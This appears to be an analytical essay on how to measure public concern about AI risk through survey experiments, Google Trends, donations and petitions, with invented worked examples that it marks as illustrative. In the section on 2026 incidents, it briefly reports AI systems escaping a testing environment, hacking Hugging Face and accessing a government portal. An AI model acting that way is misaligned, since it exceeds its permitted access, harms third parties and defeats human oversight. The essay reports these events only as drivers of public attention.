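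According to Hanretty and colleagues, people asked for their most important issue often mention something they have heard a lot about, even if it does not matter to them personally. They also argue that people have little insight into how they make decisions. They cite an earlier conjoint experiment by Leeper and Robison, in which people's own ratings of an issue's importance did not predict their choices, and marketing studies in which importance inferred from choices predicted real decisions better than ratings did.

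Some evidence suggests that people made these choices carefully. The researchers did not force the five positions on an issue into their logical order, but people's choices put them in that order for 30 of the 34 issues. In each of the other four, one neighbouring pair was reversed, by too little to rule out chance. When both candidates took identical positions, 75 percent of answers were "not sure".

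An issue on which most voters agree, such as AI safety, can rank low even if voters heavily punish candidates who disagree with them. British voters heavily penalised candidates who wanted a privatised health service, but the issue ranked only 23rd because almost 80 percent wanted little or no private involvement. If AI safety standards have 90 percent support and the two sides are 2 units apart, the issue scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.36. An issue that splits voters evenly, with the sides only 1 unit apart, scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it ranks higher even though voters punish disagreement about it half as heavily. The distance between the sides is therefore a better guide than the rank for a candidate deciding whether to oppose the standards.

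The measure also requires issues on which people take different sides. Almost nobody wants higher grocery bills or an AI disaster, so the experiment would have to ask about policies, such as price controls or a tax cut for the cost of living, and licences, safety tests or a pause for AI. The weight people give to one such policy may be a poor measure of how much the broader problem matters to them.

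### Experiments on AI messages

Message tests are simpler than conjoint experiments. A researcher shows people an argument or advertisement and records their reaction. Most of the published tests on AI come from organisations with a political interest in the result.

Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos tested between January 2025 and March 2026 to measure how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics. The example in the deck warns that AI could eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. It then promises a guaranteed job to anyone AI replaces, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and protection against losing a home.

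*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the deck a Democratic messaging document and says the 75 percent figure has no credible empirical basis. A false claim can still win votes, so this objection does not show that Blue Rose measured the video's effect incorrectly. A bigger problem for measuring salience is that the video combines a warning about AI with several expensive promises. Free health care might have won votes without any mention of AI. To isolate the effect of the warning, Blue Rose would need to test the same promises with and without it.

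ITIF also objects to the deck's forced-choice questions. In one, people chose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". Fifty-eight percent chose help for workers and 20 percent chose incentives for companies. Blue Rose chose the trade-off, and a version in which helping workers meant higher taxes or slower medical progress might well have given a different result.

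*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws. The institute tested five quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty percent of voters agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with one by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man.

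Statements praising AI drew less agreement. Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the benefits of faster scientific progress, and 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Agreement bias should affect all five statements similarly, so comparing them is more useful than looking at any single figure. But few people would reject a call for moral discernment on any subject, and agreeing with the pope does not show that AI affects someone's vote.

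### Candidates' positions on AI

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on candidates. They told each person that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions:

- AI companies should be legally liable for harms to children.
- Congress should limit state regulation of AI, a policy known as federal preemption.
- The government should speed up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers.

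The researchers then asked respondents whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. They randomly assigned both the candidate's party and position.

Supporting liability helped Republican and Democratic candidates among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, but not in other states. The Institute for Family Studies concludes that favouring rapid AI development hurts Republicans politically, particularly in red states.

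The experiment provides fair evidence that voters prefer liability to preemption, because it randomly assigned which position each person heard about. It provides much weaker evidence of how they would vote. A committed Democrat might say that a Republican's support for liability makes her more likely to vote for him, and still never do it. Toscano and Stone advise taking reports of vote-switching "with a grain of salt".

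The findings for particular groups are less certain. Three positions, two candidate parties, two groups of voters and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with an average of about 170 people in each. If 30 percent of a group that size said "more likely" and 20 percent said "less likely", the net result of +10 would have a margin of error of about 10 points before weighting. If no position had any effect, about two of the 36 results would still look statistically significant by chance. The finding about preemption in red states is more certain than most, because the researchers interviewed extra people in Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, four of the 17 states in that group.

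None of the three positions concerned AI escaping human control. The most popular one was about protecting children, which voters might reward regardless of the technology involved. The experiment also included no positions on prices, immigration or abortion for comparison. Because people reported only a change in their support, the results do not show how large the effect of an AI position is compared with the effect of party.

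The seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg compared only features of AI regulation. The 12-point advantage for safety over innovation was about four times as large as the gap between government and industry control, or between international and national rules. Of the three features, safety therefore mattered most to respondents. Because the choices did not include tax cuts, the study cannot show whether anyone would give one up for safety.

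No published experiment appears to have compared the effect of a candidate's AI position with the effects of party and other issues, or to have varied whether the AI industry funded the candidate. A pollster could do both without much difficulty by varying the candidates' party, their positions on taxes, immigration, health care and AI safety tests, and their largest source of campaign money. With 2,000 people judging five pairs of candidates each, the study would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points. The study should show each candidate's party, because people who don't see it may guess it from the candidate's position on AI.

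### Elections in which nobody mentions AI

The main weakness of these experiments is that they raise AI as an issue with every participant, which campaigns may avoid doing with voters. For example, the political group American Mission is part of Leading the Future, a network whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Before the March 2026 primary in Texas, the group ran an advertisement promoting the congressional candidate Chris Gober as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, though it referred to technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

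A line reading "Largest donor: AI industry" in a conjoint experiment would have given people information that the advertisement left out. Suppose that line reduced a candidate's support by 10 points. If only one voter in ten learned about the money during the campaign, and those voters reacted as people did in the experiment, the candidate would lose about 1 point. If both candidates had similar backing, neither would lose support.

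Showing only a few features of each candidate makes the problem worse. Hanretty and colleagues acknowledge that people who know only three things about a candidate may give weight to issues they would ignore in a real election. A pollster could test this by giving some people profiles with three features and others profiles with ten. If the effect of a candidate's position on AI shrank sharply in the longer profiles, it would probably shrink further in a real campaign.

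Hanretty and colleagues defend the method by arguing that an issue's importance should mean how much it can change what people do. On that view, the experiment estimates what would happen if candidates took opposing positions and voters knew about them. The death penalty could matter to British voters even though no major party offered them a choice on it. The researchers suggest that measures like theirs could have revealed the divide over Europe before it led to Brexit.

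This is a good reply if the goal is to learn whether AI could become an election issue. It does not help much in forecasting an election where candidates avoid the subject, and that forecast would also need an estimate of how many voters hear about the candidates' positions. Even if one candidate raises AI, the opponent can respond by warning about China or promising different rules. An experiment that shows voters only the first candidate's position is likely to overstate how many votes that position would move.

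## Search data as a measure of attention to AI risk

Experiments with invented candidates bring up AI with every participant. Search data avoid this problem because people choose what to type into Google. They also usually search alone, so they have less reason to hide an embarrassing worry than they would with an interviewer.

Google Trends is a free tool that shows how the popularity of a search term changes over time. Mellon (2013), in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?*, points out that it offers weekly figures for almost every country, whereas surveys are so expensive that pollsters ask most questions only occasionally.

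### How Google Trends calculates its index

Google Trends does not report how many people searched for something. It draws a random sample of searches, works out what share of them were for the chosen term, and rescales the shares so that the highest becomes 100. The index for period $t$ is

$$I_t = 100 \times \frac{s_t/N_t}{\max_k\,(s_k/N_k)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the number of searches for the term, $N_t$ is the number of all searches, and the denominator is the highest share in any period the user asked for. These figures for one term are invented and ignore sampling error.

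| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index, downloaded in August 2026 | Index, downloaded in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 20,000 | 1 billion | 0.002% | 25 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 40,000 | 2 billion | 0.002% | 25 | 20 |
| July 2026 | 160,000 | 2 billion | 0.008% | 100 | 80 |
| September 2026 | 200,000 | 2 billion | 0.010% | Not yet available | 100 |

Searches for the term doubled between June 2016 and June 2026, but Google's index stayed flat because it measures the term's share of all searches, and total searches also doubled. Google scales each month's figure relative to the peak month. When September set a new peak, July's figure fell from 100 to 80 between the two downloads, although July's searches had not changed.

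For the same reason, a score of 100 for "AI extinction" in one chart and 100 for "gas prices" in another does not mean that people searched for them equally often. To compare the two, a researcher has to enter both in the same request, which can hold up to five terms.

Sampling adds noise that the chart does not show. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, warn that Google discloses neither the size of its sample nor a margin of error. Identical requests made on different days can produce series that move in opposite directions. The problem is worst for rare terms. Suppose Google's sample contains 25 searches for "AI extinction" in a typical week. The count could vary between about 15 and 35 by chance, so the index could double with no change in interest. Averaging 20 independent samples would narrow that range to between 23 and 27.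 This is why Hölzl and colleagues recommend repeating the download on several days.

### Testing search terms against polls

In *Internet search data and issue salience*, Mellon (2014) tested whether American searches follow the answers to Gallup's most-important-problem question. The method has three steps. The researcher first chooses a term that plausibly reflects concern about the issue, such as "council housing" for housing in Britain. The researcher then checks what people were looking for, since someone searching for "jobs" might want work or a film about Steve Jobs. Google's list of related searches helps to identify and exclude irrelevant ones. Finally, the researcher tests whether search volume rises and falls with the poll.

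Searches passed for four issues between 2004 and 2010: fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. They did less well on other subjects. Mellon reports in *Making Inferences About Elections and Public Opinion Using Incidentally Collected Data* that fewer than half of the plausible search series passed the second and third steps in each country studied: 5 of 20 in the United States, 14 of 39 in the United Kingdom and 5 of 12 in Spain. Some of these may have passed by chance, because about one in 20 unrelated series would match a poll at the usual level of statistical significance.

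The timing may also have helped. Fuel prices soared and collapsed in 2008 and the economy fell into crisis, so the poll results changed enough to compare with changes in searches. When an issue always gets about the same share of poll answers, this kind of test can't show a match, even if searches closely reflect people's worries.

Ripberger (2011), in *Capturing Curiosity*, compared searches about health care, global warming and terrorism with a different benchmark, coverage in the New York Times, and found that the two matched on all three issues. This supports using searches to measure attention, but it is an easier test than Mellon's. News makes people look things up, so searches could closely follow coverage even if nobody considered the subject a problem.

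Even when searches match polls about problems, they may not predict party support. Lorenz, Beck and colleagues found in *Google Trends as a tool for public opinion research* that German searches describing immigration as a threat did not consistently predict support for the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland in polls. Immigration was one of the issues on which Mellon had found that American searches matched polls about problems.

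Most researchers skip these checks. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends, most of them to measure issue salience. Only 22 percent of the salience studies tested their search terms in any way, and 7 percent of all 360 studies checked whether a second download gave the same result.

### Choosing terms for AI risk

As far as is known, nobody has published a set of AI-risk terms that passed all three of Mellon's steps. A researcher should use Google's related searches to check the guesses below about who types each term.

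| Search term | Who probably types it | What it would mostly measure |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | People looking for a chatbot or an image generator | Demand for products |
| "AI risk" | Students writing essays, and staff who manage risk at companies | Study and office work |
| "AI taking jobs" | Workers, and students choosing a career | Worry about employment |
| "data center near me" | Residents worried about a building plan, and technicians looking for work | Local disputes and job hunting |
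| "will AI kill us" | People who have just seen an alarming headline | Fear of extinction, or curiosity about it |

If searches for "AI risk" drop every summer and over Christmas, the series probably reflects students' homework. Each search term also needs its own index. In a combined index, the huge number of product searches that include "AI" would hide everything else. Even without "AI", the total would mix fears that may lead to support for different laws.

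The wording of open survey answers is a good source of candidate search terms. Google Trends lets users combine terms with a plus sign and exclude words with a minus sign, so an index of fear of extinction could include "AI extinction" and "AI kill humans" but leave out searches that mention a movie. Hölzl and colleagues advise against using Google's ready-made "topics", which group related searches, because Google does not disclose what they contain. In one test, a topic scored lower in places than a single keyword that it should have included.

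The researcher should publish the search terms, place and dates before looking at the series. Someone who compares 100 unrelated terms with a poll will find about five that match by chance. It also helps to choose the terms using one period and test them on a later one.

Checking search data against polls is the hardest step for AI, because so few respondents name it. Suppose the true share of Gallup respondents who name computers and technology averages 0.6 percent and typically varies by 0.2 points from month to month. A poll of 1,000 people adds a typical sampling error of 0.24 points, which is larger than the real movement. Even a search series that tracked the true share perfectly would then have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the poll. With seven monthly polls, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be statistically significant, so the perfect series would fail about two times in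 three. It would need around 17 months of unrounded poll figures to have a four-in-five chance of passing. A failed test would therefore reveal little about AI searches, at least until many more people name AI.

Even well-tested search terms can stop working when people change their vocabulary. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October that American searches for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, had tripled while interest in "AI" was falling. The rest of the world ignored the new name. An index based on "AI" could have shown Americans losing interest when some of them had only switched words. The renaming may also have ruined "super intelligence" as a measure of attention to AI risk. People who searched for it before were quite likely to be reading about machines that outperform humans, but now they may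 just want to know what the president means by it.

### When people ask a chatbot instead

Chatbots cause a more gradual break in the series. *We Need Google Trends for AI* (Marsh, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which roughly half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily.

Suppose 100,000 people asked Google in one month of 2022 whether AI would take their job. By 2026, 200,000 people ask every month, but 60 percent of them ask a chatbot instead. Google gets the other 80,000, so if its total traffic is unchanged, the index falls from 100 to 80 even though interest has doubled.

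The index measures shares, so it would not change if people moved their questions on every subject to chatbots at the same rate. Questions about AI have probably moved faster than most, since people who are interested in AI tend to use it. But people who distrust AI may keep using Google, and their questions would then make up a growing share of Google searches. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Comparing searches about AI with searches about another worry, such as nuclear war, would remove changes that affect both, but not this difference between users.

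The way people search is also changing. WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* reports that AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, has more than a billion monthly users and that people now type long, specific questions. A worried bookkeeper who once typed "AI taking jobs" might now ask whether she should retrain at 45, and a fixed list of search terms would miss her question.

No public tool tracks chatbot prompts the way Google Trends tracks searches. Marsh and colleagues asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for figures on prompts about the 2024 German state elections. Microsoft supplied some, in which election prompts rose from between 2,000 and 4,000 per state in August to more than 6,000 in September, the month of the elections. Prompts can therefore reflect political attention. But Microsoft released mostly monthly totals for a few keywords, and the researchers could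 not see what people had asked. Public collections of donated conversations are more detailed, but they are small and their users are not typical.

### Attention after the incidents of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave people several reasons to look up AI risk. On 22 July, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its systems had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By mid-September, Hashim and colleagues report, the heads of all the major AI companies had called for slower development, and President Trump had replied that there was a conspiracy against AI.

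No published study appears to have tracked searches, Wikipedia page views or social media posts through these events, so how fast attention faded is unknown. Most available figures are view counts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views on X by 9 September. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

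A view count can only rise, so it cannot show attention fading. It also doesn't measure how many people saw a post. Lichtenberg writes of "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post several times. Many of the viewers were presumably outside the United States, and some may have thought Coxon was wrong. Lichtenberg mentions a theory by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein that repeating a claim can make it seem more plausible, which can make people appear to agree more than they do.

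Almost nobody in the national Times/Siena poll in October named AI or data centers as their deciding issue, which suggests that this attention did not change most voters' priorities. Attention may have faded by then, or people may have followed the story without considering it a reason to choose a candidate.

Counting posts instead of views would create a different bias. Mellon points out that a stream of posts gives the most weight to the people who post most, and that half of all Twitter accounts in 2013 had at most one follower. Researchers should sample users to learn what they think and weight posts by audience to learn what users see, but neither method would give a sample of the public. In one study Mellon describes, the correlation between the mood of tweets and opinion polls sometimes reached 0.8 but was often zero or negative.

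Wikipedia publishes daily view counts for each article, which are not sampled or rescaled like Google's search data. If twice as many people open the article on existential risk from AI, its count doubles. But English-language articles have readers worldwide, and a link from a popular website can send thousands of people to a page they would not otherwise have looked for.

Either source could show how fast attention fades. One simple measure is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the extra attention to disappear. If $b$ is the usual level before the event, $A_0$ is the peak and $A_t$ is the level $t$ days later, the half-life is

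$$h = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln\dfrac{A_0-b}{A_t-b}}$$

Suppose a search index normally stands at 20, jumps to 100 and falls to 40 six days later. The extra attention has dropped from 80 to 20, which means it has halved twice, so its half-life is three days. If the index then settles at 30 instead of 20, the event may have had a lasting effect. For an election months away, that effect would matter more than the height of the spike.

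The September warnings would be hard to study this way, because other alarming news about AI followed within about three weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists three more incidents between 24 and 28 September. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal, OpenAI reported unexpected contact between its agents and American government websites, and the company then delayed a new model over safety concerns. Each could have produced a new spike in searches before the last one faded. Trump's reply also complicates the data, because someone who searched for "AI conspiracy" that week may have been more interested in Trump than in AI.

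### Searchers and voters

Google's users are not a sample of voters, because they include teenagers and foreign citizens and exclude people who rarely go online. Researchers cannot correct this by weighting, because Google does not reveal who made the searches. Its users also change over time, so a rise in searches may come from different people searching rather than the same people becoming more interested.

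People may also search for something without worrying about it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Marta might look up what happened, read two articles and go back to thinking about rent. Owen might not search at all because he already reads about AI safety every day. Marta would then raise the index and Owen would not, even though AI affects only his vote.

Comparing searches across places can sometimes reveal more about votes than tracking them nationally over time. Hölzl and colleagues describe a study by Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who used searches for a racial slur to measure racial hostility in different parts of the United States. The results suggested that hostility lost Barack Obama far more votes in 2008 than survey answers had indicated. The method depends on a search term that people with a particular attitude are much more likely than others to use. There may be no such term for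 AI risk, since a person who fears extinction, a student and someone who finds the idea ridiculous could all type the same words.

Opposition to data centers would be easier to study with search data, because a researcher could compare local searches with the results of local ballot measures. The comparison would still be difficult in small towns, because Google Trends reports a zero whenever too few people search for a term.

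## Donations, petitions and other costly actions

Writing to a senator or giving money to a campaign is stronger evidence that a person cares about AI risk than typing "will AI kill us" into a search box. The search takes a few seconds, while writing or donating takes time or money that the person could have spent on something else. But few people do these things, and those who do are not typical voters.

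### What an action costs

The table gives invented costs for four actions, valuing an hour of a person's time at $30.

| Action | What it takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signing an online petition | 1 minute | $0.50 |
| Writing to an official | 20 minutes | $10 |
| Attending a hearing or protest | 3 hours | $90 |
| Giving money | A $100 donation | $100 |

The order is only approximate, since a $5 donation costs less than a letter. A simple model of the decision is that person $i$ acts when

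$$p_i v_i + s_i > c_i$$

Here $v_i$ is how much the person values the change they are asking for, $p_i$ is how much they think their action raises the chance of getting it, $s_i$ is the satisfaction of taking part, and $c_i$ is the cost. If people differed only in $v_i$, the people who took each action would be those whose $v_i$ was above some threshold. The threshold would be lower for signing a petition than for going to a hearing.

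People differ in how much time and money they have, and in whether they hear about a chance to act. Attending a hearing costs someone who works evenings a shift's pay, while a retired engineer gives up only a free evening. A hundred dollars may be a week's groceries for the evening worker but a small sum for a technology executive. The worker may also never hear about a petition. Acting is therefore good evidence that a person cares, but not acting is poor evidence of indifference.

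### The gun-control paradox

American gun control is the best-known case of action diverging from opinion. In surveys in 1978 and 2011, majorities of Americans favoured a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. The 2011 split was 57 to 43 percent, according to Schuman and Presser's *The Gun Control Paradox* in Contexts. In that survey, they followed the question with three others about how strongly people held their opinions.

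| Follow-up question, 2011 | Which side scored higher |
|---|---|
| How strong are your feelings, compared with other public issues? | Supporters of permits |
| How important is a candidate's position when you vote for Congress? | Opponents, by a small margin |
| Have you ever written to an official or given money? | Opponents, by a wide margin |

Thirteen percent of opponents of permits had both written and given money, compared with 3 percent of supporters. In a sample of 1,000 people, that would be about 56 opponents and 17 supporters. A member of Congress who judged public opinion by these activists would have thought that 77 percent of people opposed permits, when 43 percent did.

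The question about strength of feeling wrongly suggested that supporters were more active than opponents. The question about voting correctly suggested that opponents were more active, but the gap between the two sides was small and gave little indication of how much more active they were. Schuman and Presser (1981), in *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, had already found that strong feelings went with action among opponents of permits but not among supporters. They suggested that opponents were better organised, so an opponent who felt strongly was more likely to have a group that told them what to do.

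The 2011 survey fits this explanation. Among opponents who had both written and given money, 34 percent belonged to the National Rifle Association, compared with 4 percent of other opponents. But people already keen enough to write to Congress may also be more likely to join the association, and some may have counted their membership fee as a donation.

The gap in activism between supporters of gun rights and supporters of gun control depends on the action and the period. In January 2013, Pew Research Center found that 23 percent of people who put gun rights first had given money to an organisation with a position on guns, compared with 5 percent of those who put gun control first. The gap was smaller for contacting an official, which 15 percent and 8 percent had done. In May, Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the previous six months, most of which came after the December 2012 mass shooting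 at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Gun-control supporters still trailed on most measures of activism, but on one the gap was only 2 points, at 9 percent to 11 percent.

Asking whether people have "ever" acted on an issue favours movements that have existed for decades, because their supporters have had more time to act. In a later Pew survey reported by The Washington Times (2017), 28 percent of gun owners had given money at some point, but only 12 percent had in the past year. A fair comparison between AI and guns would ask about the past year for both.

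Support for AI safety standards is much more lopsided than support for gun permits, with 86 percent in favour and 9 percent opposed in Quinnipiac's September poll. If supporters and opponents were as active as their counterparts in the gun survey, supporters would still make up about two-thirds of the most active people. Opponents would have to be almost ten times as likely as supporters to act for equal numbers from each side to do so. No published poll appears to have asked both sides of the AI debate Schuman and Presser's question about past action, although it would be easy to add.

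### AI money in the 2026 elections

The largest donations made because of AI are little help in measuring voters' concern, because a total doesn't show how many people gave. A $20 million total could come from one company or from a million people giving $20 each. These donations went to super PACs, which may raise unlimited amounts to spend on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. The money came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports safety rules.

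Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. A few donors changing their minds would explain this more simply than public support for the AI industry vanishing within a year, so the group's income is a poor measure of public opinion. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said the investor regretted giving. Hashim and Irwin attribute the drop partly to voters wanting regulation. Voters may well have influenced the donors, but the lack of donations doesn't establish that, and the group and its affiliates still had over $20 million in the bank.

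Announced totals can overstate even what donors gave. By mid-October the network had spent $28.4 million on the elections, which together with its remaining cash comes to about half of the original $100 million. The rest may have gone to staff and other costs, or some of it may have been pledged but never paid.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to the safety side. That is closer to how an issue public behaves, but these donors know far more about AI than most voters do, and their own jobs are at stake.

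The relevant figure for measuring salience is the number of ordinary people who gave small amounts because of AI, but nobody appears to have published it. Federal records could supply part of it, because political committees must name donors who give more than $200 in a year and report smaller gifts as a single total. For example, a committee that reported $200,000 in small gifts averaging $25 would have received about 8,000 gifts, although some people would have given more than once.

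Gifts to candidates are harder to interpret. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supports AI regulation. Someone who sent Bores $20 might have done so because of AI, housing, or dislike of the other candidates. Gifts to groups that work only on AI would be better evidence.

### Petitions and protests about AI

Campaigns against AI risk have drawn small numbers so far. PauseAI Global, which wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI, had collected about 1,000 signatures from several countries for its petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* (2026) by 12 February, days before the summit in India that the petition was meant to influence. Later that month, around 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls this the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on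 the risks of AI. PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, turned out in equal numbers, so only about half the marchers may have come because they feared extinction.

Data centers mobilise far more people than AI risk does. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that a petition in one small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data-center project. It also reports that over 800 community groups in 49 states oppose such projects, and that some town halls had to move outdoors to fit everyone. There seem to be no published figures on total attendance at these town halls, or on how many people have written to Congress about AI risk.

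The essay treats this contrast as evidence that extinction fails to move people. It may be right, but the two campaigns also differ in $p_i$, the chance that acting will work. A few hundred residents can persuade a town council to refuse a permit, while 300 marchers have little hope of changing what OpenAI builds. Residents can also organise by knocking on their neighbours' doors. The people who worry most about AI may also be reluctant to march. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

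Open letters measure something different, because their organisers often ask prominent people to sign. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk received a lot of press coverage, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found little strong evidence that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI.

All these counts lack a denominator. A thousand signatures could mean that one in five people who saw a petition signed it, or one in ten thousand. Researchers can fix this by offering the same action to everyone in a survey.

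### Experiments that offer a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran an experiment of this kind on AI. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026, the organisation randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. According to the LessWrong essay, more than a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

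No study of AI risk appears to report both the share of people who said they would sign a petition and the share who did. The closest comparison is between signing and stated opinion. According to the same essay, 89 percent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, roughly three times the share who signed. The gap would probably be wider outside a survey, because the participants had just read about AI's dangers and had the petition in front of them.

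The experiment also ranked the harms on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The scores are not percentages of people, and an index can make small differences look large. The proposal included eight versions of the reading material. If the final experiment also had eight, about 430 people read each one. The difference between two versions in the share of people who signed would then have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

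Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and also found extinction to be the weakest theme. They disagree with Social Change Lab about jobs, which they rank alongside harm to children as one of the two most promising themes for mobilising people. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI or study AI policy, and they argue for the strategy that their test supports.

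The AI harm that alarms people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms ranked highest on its index of willingness to act. The LessWrong essay reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

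These experiments tested how reading about extinction affects people, not whether people who already fear it are more likely to act than people who don't. Someone who already fears extinction might ignore a leaflet about it because they know the arguments, but still sign the petition.

### When attitudes and actions move separately

Larger experiments on other subjects suggest that changes in opinion are a poor predictor of changes in behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and facial recognition. A control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. The paper's two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

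Conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Chatbots told to give facts about the issue changed opinions more than most others, yet in the second experiment they had the smallest effect on signing of the eight approaches. Across versions, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second.

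These correlations are much less certain than the effects on signing, because they compare only 15 versions of a conversation in one experiment and eight in the other. By the standard formula, the true value could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The correlations also compare versions rather than people, so they don't show whether a person who cares more is more likely to sign.

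The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and behaviour mainly among people who already had, which helps to explain the pattern. Marta already agrees with Owen about safety tests, so a campaign that got her to write to her representative would not change polls about the tests. A campaign that persuaded her sceptical neighbour would raise support in the polls but might not produce a letter.

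### Building a real choice into a survey

Hackenburg and colleagues' method would work just as well in a survey about AI risk. Participants who said they were willing to sign a petition could open its page, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who completed these steps as having signed. They passed the details on without storing them, so a pollster using this method could link a signature to a person's survey answers without keeping a list of names.

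To measure how far people overstate their intentions, the pollster should ask a random half of the sample whether they would sign a petition and give the other half the real petition. No one should get both, because people who have just said they would sign may feel obliged to follow through. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people say they would sign, and 120 of the other 1,000 actually sign. The stated rate is then 40 percent and the real rate is 12 percent.

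For donations, the pollster pays each respondent a bonus, say $2, which they can keep or give to any of several causes. The list might include a food bank, cancer research, a climate group and an AI safety organisation, in random order so that no cause gains from always coming first. Here is an invented result for 2,000 people.

| Where the money went | Average per person | Share of donations |
|---|---|---|
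| Kept | $1.40 | – |
| Food bank | $0.30 | 50% |
| Cancer research | $0.21 | 35% |
| Climate group | $0.06 | 10% |
| AI safety organisation | $0.03 | 5% |

When a survey asks people to donate money, the amount they keep matters as much as how they rank the causes. Someone who gives nothing to any cause may be short of money, so the pollster learns little about what they think of AI. A registered experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has people divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social problems. The registered outcome is how they divide the money, which is a good measure of relative priorities but can't show what they would give up for a cause unless they can also keep the money.

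People also give away a bonus more readily than their own wages, especially if the bonus is small. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the bonus from 50 pence to £4 to see how much the amount mattered. Instead of paying 2,000 people $2 each, a pollster could promise $100 to 40 of them, chosen at random, and ask all 2,000 to decide in advance what to do with the money. Either approach would cost $4,000, and $100 is enough to make most people think about their decision. The disadvantage is that each person's decision has only a one-in-fifty chance of being carried out.

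Whether people donate also depends on what they think of the organisation. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants redirect donations to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, so that general generosity would not be mistaken for support for the petition's sponsor. A survey on AI could offer two organisations with different approaches, since someone who fears extinction from AI might still dislike PauseAI.

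Offering people several actions that take different amounts of money or effort shows more than offering one. An experiment on climate messages did this by offering 31,324 Americans three broad kinds of action, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). Tedious tasks are another option, but they may be less reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues had people click a screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for charity. The conversations they tested added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

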